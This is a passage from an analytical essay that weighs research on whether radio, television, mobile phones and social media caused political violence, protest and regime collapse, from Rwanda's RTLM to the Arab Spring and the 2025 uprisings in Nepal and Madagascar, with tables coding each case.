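Straus's comparison of maps is less persuasive. He tried four guesses at the station's range, and none matched the places where killing started earliest. He relied on court testimony that the stronger transmitter was in the capital, Kigali, and he assumed that mountainous regions had poor reception. According to the broadcasting records that Yanagizawa-Drott used, the main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west and was ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali. Straus counts the early killing in parts of the north-west as evidence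 against radio, but if the main transmitter was there, radio could have contributed to it. The region was also the extremists' political base, which could explain the early killing instead.

The two researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Straus thinks radio had a "marginal but real" effect, coordinating local leaders and encouraging the most violent. An effect of 10 percent, concentrated among militias, fits that description fairly well. Perpetrators who said radio had incited them were also more likely to have led attacks. But confessions are a poor guide to motives, since a prisoner might blame the radio to excuse himself, or not mention it because he remembers a neighbour's visit more easily.

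In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for a free-speech organisation, doubts that signal coverage shows who was listening. Only about 20 percent of the population lived within reach of the signal, but 34 percent of households owned a radio. People in rural Africa often carry radios to the fields, listen in bars or visit a neighbour who has better reception. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told everyone what he had heard.

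Danning is right that reception is an imperfect measure of exposure, but this makes a false positive less likely. If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map shows, so the comparison would usually understate the station's effect.

His statistical test is a stronger challenge. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict which of the others had more participants. It ranked pairs of villages correctly 64.4 percent of the time with radio included and 64.5 percent of the time without it. Radio could have had a small effect and still failed this test, because participation differed between villages for many other reasons. But the radio finding deserves less confidence than its statistical significance suggests, because including radio did not improve the predictions.

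The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data for whole communes, and Danning reports that she found no significant link between coverage and the level of killing. Her earlier work found that violence started sooner in communes with more coverage. *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) used new coverage data and also found that violence was more likely to begin at once in areas with reception. The evidence that radio sped up the killing therefore now comes from more than one dataset, but the estimate of 51,000 extra participants depends on one study's method.

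Comparisons between villages can't show whether Rwanda would have avoided genocide without RTLM. The country had been at war with Tutsi-led rebels since October 1990, almost three years before the station opened. Under the Political Instability Task Force's rules, the genocide is part of the episode that began with that war, so it is not a separate onset of instability that RTLM could have caused.

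### Broadcasters outside the government's control

In the United States, private companies owned the stations, and a popular speaker could buy time on them. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, drew up to 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 presidential election but had turned against him by 1936, and he later broadcast antisemitic and pro-fascist views.

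In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), Tianyi Wang estimated Coughlin's influence using differences in radio reception caused by terrain. In counties with one standard deviation more exposure, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Wang got a similar result by comparing how counties voted before and after Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. Counties with more exposure were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi group, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

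Coughlin is probably the best example of a broadcaster using a new medium to try to turn people against a sitting democratic government. He persuaded some people, but Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states, and the candidate Coughlin backed won about 2 percent of the vote. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime to controversial speakers, and Coughlin soon lost his national audience. Station owners could keep him off the air even though the government had no monopoly on broadcasting.

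A broadcast can also provoke people it was not meant to reach. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, 2014) examines Croatian villages near the border with Serbia about a decade after the two sides fought a war. Some of the villages could receive Serbian public radio, which was made for listeners in Serbia. Many Croats tuned in for the music and entertainment and also heard nationalist content. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won a few percentage points more of the vote, and offensive graffiti about Serbs was more common.

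Villages that receive a Serbian station may also be closer to Serbia and have suffered more in the war, so the researchers compared villages in the same small area and ran a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, Croats who listened to Serbian radio expressed more hostility towards Serbs. Propaganda also pushed listeners away from its message in German cities without a history of antisemitism, but there it reduced ethnic hostility.

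Foreign broadcasts had a more deliberate effect in occupied Italy. Danning cites a 2017 study by Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues that used sunspot activity, which changes how well distant signals carry, to study the effect of BBC broadcasts. It found more resistance activity where and when people could hear the BBC better. Rulers therefore have good reason to jam foreign stations. Coup plotters also have good reason to seize the national station, because the government can use it against them. When four French generals rebelled in Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey them. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to follow their officers, and the coup collapsed within days.

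### Media density and civil war

All these studies compare places within one country or on either side of a border. *Not by the Sword Alone* (Warren, 2014) instead compares whole countries, and finds that those with more mass media had far fewer civil wars. If mass media caused this difference, the risk ratio for radio and television would be well below 1.

His measure, media density, combines newspapers, radio sets and televisions relative to population. Warren began collecting the figures for his doctoral dissertation, *Communicative Structure and the Emergence of Armed Conflict* (2008), which covers 177 countries from 1945 to 1999. Media density measures how many people the mass media can reach, regardless of who owns them or what they carry. But governments owned the leading radio and television stations in much of the world for most of that period, so the index partly measures how easily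 a government could address its own population.

Warren's explanation depends on economies of scale. Making a programme costs much the same whether a thousand or ten million people hear it, so a government addressing the whole nation pays far less per listener than a small rebel movement addressing one region or ethnic group. As more people own sets, the government's advantage grows, and rebels find it harder to recruit. Police and soldiers can also suppress a rebellion, but Warren argues that mass media help make people willing to obey.

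Warren's dissertation adds a second reason, which he calls the collective audience. People who watch the national news know that millions of others are watching too, and this makes the nation feel more like a community. He tested the idea with surveys of more than 30,000 people in 38 countries and found that dense national media made people more attached to their country.

However, rich countries with competent governments have both more televisions and fewer civil wars. Suppose media have no effect, and half the world's countries have a yearly risk of civil war of 0.5 percent and the other half 3.5 percent. If nine-tenths of the safer countries have dense media and only one-tenth of the others do, the yearly risk will be 0.8 percent in countries with dense media and 3.2 percent in the rest. The media would seem to cut the risk by three-quarters. Controlling for income can reduce this problem,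 but income doesn't fully measure how well a state works. Conflict can also lower media density, because people in a country close to war buy fewer televisions.

The relationship may also differ for a medium that has only begun to spread. Murphy found that it reverses in countries with very few newspapers and radio and television sets, where more media went with more conflict. This would fit Warren's own theory. If only the capital and a few towns can hear a broadcast, the government gains little from economies of scale, and a newspaper or station for one region faces less competition. An average taken over half a century may therefore be a poor guide to the first years of a new technology.

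The broad finding has some support within Africa. In a later study, which Danning summarises, Warren found less collective violence in places with more radios, but more of it in places with more mobile phone coverage. This is plausibly because radio sends everybody the same message while phones let small groups organise, but people with radios are also likely to be richer and to live nearer to the authorities.

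### Television

The best evidence on television and dictatorship comes from East Germany, where most households could watch West German channels. The main exception was the area around Dresden, which other East Germans called the valley of the clueless. It lay too far from the western transmitters and partly in a deep valley.

In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could watch western television with those who could not, using surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret. They used living near Dresden as an instrumental variable because it strongly affected whether people could watch. Those who could watch were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, although one might expect that seeing West German prosperity every evening would turn people against communism.

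Kern and Hainmueller attribute western television's calming effect in East Germany to what people watched, which was mainly entertainment. They argue that western films and series made life in a dull country more bearable. Applications for permission to emigrate were also more common in regions where people could not watch, which suggests more discontent there. The comparison would be misleading if people in Dresden, where reception was poor, were discontented for some other reason, such as the notoriously bad repair of the city's old buildings. But by the 1980s the regime tolerated western television and allowed cable systems that carried it, as if it believed in the effect.

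Western television does not seem to have started the revolution of 1989 either. Danning cites a study by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern that found no link between its availability and where people protested. Television did help on 9 November, when an East German official mistakenly announced at a live press conference that the border was open immediately. Western news programmes repeated the announcement, and crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall. This was coordination rather than persuasion, because the broadcasts gave people who already wanted to cross a reason to go that night.

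Broadcasts do not always serve the interests of whoever controls the transmitter, since West German television made East Germans more content with their own government. But television that carried political news usually did serve those interests. In Russia's parliamentary election of 1999, only one national channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the channel lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Adena and colleagues put its persuasion rate at 65 percent. A state-controlled company took over the channel in 2001.

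In stable democracies, television may have calmed politics by giving people something else to do. The economist Matthew Gentzkow compared American counties that got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the government froze new licences for several years. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), he found that television reduced turnout and could explain between a quarter and a half of its decline since the 1950s. He thinks it drew people away from newspapers and radio, which had more political news. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken compared villages whose reception differed because of mountains. He found that villages with better reception took less part in local government and reported less trust in other people.

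Lower turnout and weaker trust may be bad for a democracy, but they are far less severe than civil war. An audience that stays home in the evening is also harder to mobilize for street protests.

### Coding radio and television

The table covers the same four countries as the one for newspapers and the telegraph, and mass adoption again means that a quarter of households had a set. The dates outside Germany are estimates from the number of licences or sets, and could be wrong by two or three years.

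| Place and start date | First onset afterwards | Lag | Windows that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, United States, arrival, 1920 | None within fifty years | | None |
| Radio, United States, mass adoption, about 1927 | None within fifty years | | None |
| Radio, United Kingdom, arrival, 1922 | Northern Ireland conflict, 1969 | 47 years | 50 years |
| Radio, United Kingdom, mass adoption, about 1930 | Northern Ireland conflict, 1969 | 39 years | 50 years |
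| Radio, France, arrival, about 1922 | Fall of the republic, 1940 | 18 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Radio, France, mass adoption, about 1936 | Fall of the republic, 1940 | 4 years | All |
| Radio, Germany, arrival, 1923 | Nazi takeover, 1933 | 10 years | All |
| Radio, Germany, mass adoption, 1932 or 1933 | Nazi takeover, 1933 | 1 year or less | All |
| Television, United States, arrival, 1939 | None within fifty years | | None |
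| Television, United States, mass adoption, about 1951 | None within fifty years | | None |
| Television, United Kingdom, arrival, 1936 | Northern Ireland conflict, 1969 | 33 years | 50 years |
| Television, United Kingdom, mass adoption, about 1954 | Northern Ireland conflict, 1969 | 15 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Television, France, arrival, 1935 | Fall of the republic, 1940 | 5 years | All |
| Television, France, mass adoption, about 1962 | None within fifty years | | None |
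| Television, West Germany, arrival, 1952 | None within fifty years | | None |
| Television, West Germany, mass adoption, about 1960 | None within fifty years | | None |

An onset of political instability came within fifty years of radio's mass adoption in three of the four countries, and within fifty years of television's in one. The Nazi takeover is the best-known case and has the shortest lag in the table. It also has the best causal evidence, but that evidence shows that radio reduced the Nazi vote until the Nazis controlled the stations.

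The French republic fell because Germany invaded, and the few hundred television sets in Paris played no part. The entry is included only because the fixed rules require it. France's change of constitution in 1958, after an army revolt in Algeria, does not count as an onset because the country remained a democracy.

The Northern Ireland conflict is more plausibly linked to television. In October 1968 a cameraman from the Irish state broadcaster filmed police beating civil rights marchers in Derry, and the pictures caused outrage far beyond the city. But the marchers' complaints about housing and voting were much older, and the footage showed real events. Dating the conflict from 1971, the first year it killed more than a hundred people, would not change any of the windows.

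The count omits several well-known cases because choosing cases by what happened next would bias it. Television reached a quarter of Yugoslav households in the late 1960s, more than twenty years before the country broke up. By the time of the breakup, the leaders of each republic largely controlled its station, and Serbian and Croatian viewers saw different versions of the same events. East Germany's peaceful revolution would not count as an onset under the Task Force's rules.

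The mass adoption of radio is harder to date in Rwanda. A third of households had a radio by 1991, so mass adoption probably came in the 1980s, and the civil war of 1990 would then fall within the ten-year window. The government ran the station that listeners had during those years. RTLM was a new broadcaster using a medium that Rwandans already had, much as the English pamphleteers of 1641 used printing technology that was more than 150 years old.

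## Mobile phones, the internet and social media

Unlike radio, which let a government speak to everyone at once, mobile phones and social networks let ordinary people speak to one another at a distance and almost for free. In the early years, few governments had a plan for controlling what people said on them. This is the best-measured case, because researchers could collect signal maps, tower records and surveys while the technology was still spreading. They have found that the effects differ for violence, protest, trust in government and the fall of regimes. Much depends on whether a medium changed people's minds or only helped them act together.

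### Coordination and persuasion

A medium *persuades* when it changes what people think, whether through argument, propaganda or news they would not otherwise have heard. It *coordinates* when people who already agree use it to learn that others will act, and where and when. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 want the mayor gone, but each will march only if at least 100 others do. If they can't tell how many others feel the same, they all stay at home. A message group in which 150 of them promise to come could bring out all 200 without changing anyone's mind about the mayor. A persuasive newspaper might raise the number of opponents to 300 and still produce no march, because none of them would know how many others would come.

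Researchers can roughly distinguish persuasion from coordination. Persuasion should change survey answers and votes, while coordination can bring people out to protest without changing either. Coordination should matter more in large cities, where people can't easily ask their neighbours whether they plan to protest, and it should work best when everyone uses the same network.

### Phones and violence

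In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres wide and recorded which had a mobile signal in 2007 and which had deadly organised violence in 2008. An otherwise average square without a signal had about a 1 percent chance of violence. Coverage added half a percentage point to that chance in their simplest model, and between one and three points when they allowed for differences between countries.

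Pierskalla and Hollenbach attribute the increase to easier coordination. Phones help rural rebels time their attacks, move separate groups over long distances and stop fighters from deserting. Because fighting can also destroy phone masts, they tried an instrumental variable, the quality of a country's business regulation, which affects how quickly phone companies expand. With this method, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of violence by 29 percentage points, or 18 after allowing for fighting in nearby squares. Only 3.3 percent of squares had any violence that year, so these estimates are too large to believe. Regulation is probably related to violence in ways that have nothing to do with phones.

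In Iraq, by contrast, new mobile coverage was followed by fewer attacks. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) compares records of when the country's largest phone company switched on each tower between 2004 and 2009 with the American military's log of attacks. Some towers brought a signal to a new area, while others only added capacity where people already had one. Attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level around the towers that brought new coverage, but not around the others. The effect was smaller across whole districts, where a typical increase in the number of towers was followed by about 10 percent fewer attacks the next month, and it faded after about two months.

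Shapiro and Weidmann think that phones helped civilians to inform on insurgents. Someone with a mobile could call the army's tip line in private, without meeting a soldier. Two details support this explanation. Attacks fell most in Sunni areas, where informing was most dangerous, and ambushes, which need a lot of coordination, fell about as much as roadside bombs did. The explanation remains unproven because the records of tips are secret.

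Insurgents disagreed about whether phones helped them. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that rebels in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. The Taliban ordered companies to turn off their towers at night so that villagers could not inform on the group. A likely reason the results in Africa and Iraq differed is that Iraq's government and its American allies could act on a tip or trace a call, and many African governments could not.

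Differences in measurement may also explain part of the gap. The African data come largely from news reports, and reporters are more likely to hear about a killing if witnesses can phone someone. News reports also often place an event in the nearest city, and cities got phones first. Shapiro and Weidmann calculate that this bias would have to be large to account for the whole African result, but they think the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. Weidmann later compared news-based records from Afghanistan with military records and found that the press missed more attacks in places without mobile coverage.

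Warren suggests a third reason, based on his theory of why radio calms politics. His *Explosive connections?* (2015) used surveys of 286,299 households in 24 African countries to map who owned radios and who owned phones. The extra violence associated with phones almost disappeared where most people had a radio. Warren argues that people mostly phone others like themselves, so phones help leaders who appeal to one group unless a national broadcaster already reaches everyone. Nearly all Iraqis had access to radio and television before mobile phones arrived, while many Africans did not.

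Warren controlled for wealth, electricity and earlier violence. His explanation is partly about persuasion, but his data don't measure it. They cover only where people owned phones and where people were killed. Bailard (2015) retested the African result by comparing ethnic groups instead of squares on a map. She examined whether phones gave groups more opportunity or more motivation to fight, and found mixed support for both.

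None of this research shows that phones start civil wars. Most of the violence in the African data was part of conflicts that had already begun, and phones may only have shifted the fighting towards areas with mobile coverage.

A study of hate crime by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova provides better evidence of both mechanisms. They found that the social network VK led to more ethnic hate crimes in Russian cities, but only where nationalists were already popular. The effect was stronger for crimes committed by several people, which points to coordination. In a survey experiment, they also found that VK had made young and less educated people more xenophobic, which is persuasion. As with Nazi radio, the effect depended on what the audience already believed.

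### Protest in Russia and Africa

VK also provides the best evidence on protest. In December 2011 Russians demonstrated in many cities against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK brought people out to protest. This is hard to tell from a simple comparison of cities, because those with many VK users were also younger, richer and better educated.

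They solved this by using an accident in how VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly students there. Their friends and relatives at home then joined early. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while the numbers they sent a few years earlier or later made no difference to VK use. According to the 2020 estimate, 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, either at the end of the Soviet Union or in 2005.

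Enikolopov and colleagues later found that they had the wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities. With the correct coordinates, the original method failed because student numbers no longer predicted VK use once the model included each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The two distances were almost identical. Their *Online Corrigendum* (2023) replaced straight-line distances with driving distances. The estimates were then about 4.3 points and 18 percent, close to the originals, though the chance of a protest could plausibly have risen by 1.6 to 11.6 points.

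The correction makes the result a little less secure, because the researchers chose the new method after the old one had failed. However, several other ways of measuring distance gave similar answers, and the direct link between student numbers and protests hardly changed. A bigger reason for caution is that simply comparing cities, without the instrument, gives an effect of only about half a point. Using an instrument can reveal an effect that a simple comparison hides, but it can also exaggerate the effect.

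The evidence strongly suggests that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate, not by turning them against the government. The ruling party did, if anything, slightly better where VK was popular. People in those cities were also less likely to say, in a survey a few weeks before the election, that they were ready to protest. Political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest and used these groups to share practical details. VK's effect on protest was larger in big cities, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both.

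The protests did not remove anyone from power. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later, and by 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to owners friendlier to the Kremlin. *Social media and protest participation*, a 2023 summary by Enikolopov and colleagues, notes that the Russian government had no time to prepare in 2011 and warns that governments which expect such protests can censor or manipulate what people see.

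*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) found that mobile phones also increased protest in Africa, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking a day off work. The study compared phone coverage with protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so networks spread more slowly in stormy areas, which provided a natural experiment. People with phones responded more strongly both to bad economic news and to other people's decisions to protest. This supports the view that phones inform people as well as help them coordinate, but the study offers little evidence that phones create discontent in good times.

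### Trust in government and votes

The strongest evidence that the internet changes people's opinions concerns confidence in government. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video and social media, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compared regions of the same country that got coverage at different times. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by roughly six percentage points.

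After 3G arrived, confidence in government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell most where the government did censor newspapers and television. After corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak of records about secret offshore companies, people with 3G were more likely to notice that their own government was corrupt. Much of 3G's effect therefore came from revealing facts that rulers had hidden. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not. Corruption alone does not explain why only populists gained.

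The coincidence of dates that people usually cite is much weaker evidence. Tamm (2025), in *Did smartphones break the world as we knew it?*, writes that smartphone sales levelled off around 2015, and that around the same time democracy began to decline worldwide and birth rates fell faster. Right-wing populist parties in five large western European countries had been winning 4 or 5 percent of the vote, and then began to gain about 1.5 points a year. Tamm compares this with the religious wars after printing and the dictatorships after radio. But anything else that happened around 2015, such as the arrival of more than a million refugees in Europe, would fit the dates equally well. V-Dem's count of countries becoming more autocratic had also already been rising for years.

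Experiments on social media itself have found smaller effects. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited more than 1,600 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group about 100 dollars each to stay off the site for four weeks. Those who stayed off knew less about the news, were a little happier, and had less polarised opinions on political issues. But they disliked the opposing party almost as much as before, and were no more or less likely to vote.

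A much larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, randomly choosing some of about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users to leave the platform for six weeks. The team found almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. In Bosnia, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked some Facebook users to leave during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left ended up with a worse opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, apparently because people in ethnically uniform towns had little contact with other groups except online.

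Experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds have had mixed results:

- During the 2020 campaign, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in order of time, instead of one ranked by the company's algorithm. After three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed.
- In the same project, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. This did not reduce polarisation either.
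- In an experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from a feed in order of time to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had shown them.
- Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in X users' feeds during the 2024 campaign. Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

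These experiments are good evidence that a few weeks or months of ordinary social media use changes political attitudes only a little. They can't show what happens when a whole country joins a platform and its politicians and journalists adapt. Someone who leaves Facebook for a month still lives among people who use it. That may be why the 3G study, which measures whole regions over a decade, found larger effects.

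The effects also seem to depend on the kind of government. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023) covered 496 studies. Digital media was associated with more political participation and better access to information, mostly in autocracies and new democracies. In established democracies, it was associated with lower trust, more support for populists and more polarisation. Most of the studies were correlational, but the smaller number that could test for cause and effect had broadly similar results.

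The same medium may threaten dictators by helping crowds form, and may weaken democracies by eroding trust. Persuasion is a more plausible cause of the harm to democracies than of the threat to dictators. Slow democratic decline counts as an instability onset only if it becomes severe.

### The Arab Spring

The uprisings of 2011 are the best-known case of revolutions linked to social media. On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Videos of the protests in his town spread on Facebook and reached a much larger audience through the satellite channel Al Jazeera. Within four weeks Tunisia's president had fled, and within three months there were protests in most of the Arab world.

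If the internet was the main cause, the countries with the most users should have been the least stable. The table uses the International Telecommunication Union's estimates of internet use in 2010.

| Country | Population online | What happened from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 37 percent | President fled. Democracy until a new president seized wide powers in 2021 |
| Egypt | 22 percent | President resigned. The army overthrew his elected successor in 2013 |
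| Libya | 14 percent | Civil war and foreign air strikes. Rebels killed the ruler |
| Yemen | 12 percent | President agreed to step down. A larger civil war began in 2014 |
| Syria | 21 percent | Civil war. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 |
| Bahrain | 55 percent | Mass protests, which the monarchy crushed with Saudi help |
| Algeria | 13 percent | Protests. The government raised subsidies and survived |
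| Jordan | 27 percent | Protests. The king changed his prime minister |
| Oman | 36 percent | Protests. The sultan changed his cabinet |
| Saudi Arabia | 41 percent | Small protests. The king announced huge public spending |
| Morocco | 52 percent | Protests. The king offered a new constitution |
| Kuwait | 61 percent | Protests. The prime minister resigned, but the monarchy was safe |
| United Arab Emirates | 68 percent | Almost no protest |
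| Qatar | 69 percent | Almost no protest |

On average, 21 percent of people were online in the five Arab countries where a ruler fell or a civil war began, compared with 46 percent in the eight that stayed stable. This doesn't mean that the internet had a calming effect, because the countries with the most users were mostly rich oil monarchies that could pay their citizens to stay quiet, while all five that broke down were republics. But the comparison does rule out the idea that wider internet use alone made countries more likely to break down, since Libya and Yemen were among the least connected in the region.

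Within Egypt, social media did help to assemble the crowds. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed about a thousand people who had protested in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Nearly half had first heard of the protests face to face and 28 percent on Facebook, and people who used social media were more likely to have come on the first day. Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun found that Twitter activity rose before the crowds grew, but only the crowds reduced the share prices of companies with political connections. Both studies support the idea that social media helped protesters coordinate. It was less needed to inform them, because most Egyptians already knew by 2011 that the police were brutal.

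At the end of January the Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones for several days, and the protests grew. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that the shutdown drew people into the streets because they had to go out to learn what was happening. Online coordination probably mattered most at the start, when a few thousand people needed to know that others would join them.

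### Recent uprisings and falling success

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing pictures of politicians' children showing off their wealth. On 8 September they marched on parliament, and police killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died. Protesters used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should lead the country, and their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister. A young party won the March 2026 election in a landslide, and its candidate, Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

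In late September 2025, protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar. The organisers, who called themselves Gen Z Mada, took ideas and symbols from Nepal. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but this did not satisfy them. In October an elite army unit joined the protesters and the president fled. The unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power and promised elections within two years.

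People in Nepal and Madagascar used social media to learn that others were ready to act. Pictures of rich politicians' children probably also changed some minds in Nepal. But the armies decided the outcome in both countries. Nepal's generals helped to negotiate an interim civilian government, and Madagascar's officers took power themselves. Young Moroccans organised on Discord in the same weeks, and their government survived by promising to spend more on health and schools.

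Successes like Nepal's have become less common. Erica Chenoweth found that about 65 percent of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 percent in the 2010s, the decade when social media spread fastest. There were more campaigns than ever in the 2010s, but they were smaller at their peak and relied more on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise online than a general strike. Tufekci makes the related argument that movements which gather a crowd in a few days skip the slow work of building an organisation that can negotiate or change tactics.

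Governments have also learned to interfere with coordination. In experiments on Chinese websites, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that might bring people together in the street. The censors evidently saw coordination as the greater danger. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the government cut the country off from the internet. It survived the protests, in which about 3,000 people died by the government's own count.

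The success rate may have fallen because easier coordination allowed more campaigns with poor prospects to start, so the fall does not show that social media made movements weaker. A useful estimate of instability multiplies the number of campaigns that began by the share that brought down a regime or led to a war. Over the 2010s, these two factors moved in opposite directions.

### Coding mobile phones and social media

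For mobile phones, the table covers the four African countries with the largest populations in 2000, a selection rule that does not depend on their politics. For social media, it covers the same four countries as the earlier tables. Adoption dates are estimates and could be wrong by two or three years, and the longer windows have not yet ended.

| Place and start date | First onset afterwards | Lag | Windows that include it |
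|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, Nigeria, arrival, about 1993 | Boko Haram's insurgency, 2009 | 16 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Phones, Nigeria, mass adoption, about 2005 | Boko Haram's insurgency, 2009 | 4 years | All |
| Phones, Egypt, arrival, about 1987 | Islamist insurgency, 1992 | 5 years | All |
| Phones, Egypt, mass adoption, about 2005 | Coup and insurgency, 2013 | 8 years | All |
| Phones, Ethiopia, arrival, 1999 | Ogaden fighting, 2007, or Tigray war, 2020 | 8 or 21 years | 25 and 50 years; also 10 if the earlier date is right |
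| Phones, Ethiopia, mass adoption, about 2011 | Tigray war, 2020 | 9 years | All |
| Phones, DR Congo, arrival, about 1987 | Collapse of the state, 1992 | 5 years | All |
| Phones, DR Congo, mass adoption, about 2009 | Already unstable | | Not counted |
| Social media, United States, arrival, about 2004 | None so far, or adverse regime change, 2025 | 21 years | None, or 25 and 50 years |
| Social media, United States, mass adoption, about 2008 | None so far, or adverse regime change, 2025 | 17 years | None, or 25 and 50 years |
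| Social media, United Kingdom, France and Germany, arrival, about 2005 | None so far | | None |
| Social media, United Kingdom, France and Germany, mass adoption, 2009 or 2010 | None so far | | None |

Phones can't have caused the conflicts that followed their arrival in Egypt and Congo, where only a few thousand rich people had one by 1992. Choosing large countries also raises the count, because a conflict reaches 1,000 deaths more easily in a country of 100 million people than in one of two million. South Africa, the next largest country, reached mass adoption around 2001 and has had no conflict onset since.

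Whether the United States counts as a case of instability depends on a disputed rating. The Task Force's usual test relies on the Polity project's 21-point scale, and in January 2025 Polity lowered the country from 8 to 0, partly because the Supreme Court had given presidents broad immunity from prosecution. A fall of eight points counts as an adverse regime change. Many political scientists would call this a decline within a democracy, so the count should be given both with and without the United States. If this was the start of instability, social media more plausibly contributed by affecting trust and votes than by bringing out crowds.

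The Arab countries are left out because a forecaster would have picked them only with hindsight. Of the 13 countries in the table that were not already unstable (Yemen was), Libya and Syria had onsets in 2011. At the normal rate, the chance of two or more onsets among them in one year would be about 3 percent, but over sixty years and half a dozen regions of similar size, chance alone should produce several such clusters. The uprisings of 2025 add one probable onset, in Madagascar, where a coup removed an elected president. Nepal's revolt was too small to count and ended in an election.

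## Counting the cases and comparing them with the normal rate

The earlier tables cover each of the ten technologies in several countries, but counting by technology requires one place for each. Choosing the places by hand would bring back the bias that the fixed list was meant to remove, because people thinking of radio, for example, would probably choose Germany. The table below therefore uses the coded place where each technology arrived first. Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo tie for mobile phones, so the table uses Egypt, the more populous country. Both had an onset in 1992.

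| Case and place | Arrival to first onset | Mass adoption to first onset | Windows from arrival | Windows from mass adoption | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, German lands | 1450 to 1524: 74 years | 1480 or 1500 to 1524: 44 or 24 years | None | 50, perhaps 25 | Strong for religion, none for war |
| Printing, China | 700 to 755, or 868 to 874: 55 or 6 years | No agreed date | None or all | Not counted | None |
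| Printing, Ottoman Empire | 1727 to 1730: 3 years | 1870 to 1875: 5 years | All | All | None |
| Uncensored press, England | 1641 to 1642 or 1659: 1 or 18 years | The same | 25 and 50, perhaps 10 | The same | Weak, and partly reversed |
| Newspapers, United States | 1833 to 1861: 28 years | 1855 to 1861: 6 years | 50 | All | Good for turnout, none for war |
| Telegraph, United Kingdom | 1840 to 1919: 79 years | 1850s to 1919: 60 years or more | None | None | Good for protest, from one American case |
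| Radio, United States | 1920: no onset | 1927: no onset | None | None | Strong, in both directions |
| Television, France | 1935 to 1940: 5 years | 1962: no onset | All | None | Strong, mostly calming |
| Mobile phones, Egypt | 1987 to 1992: 5 years | 2005 to 2013: 8 years | All | All | Moderate, in both directions |
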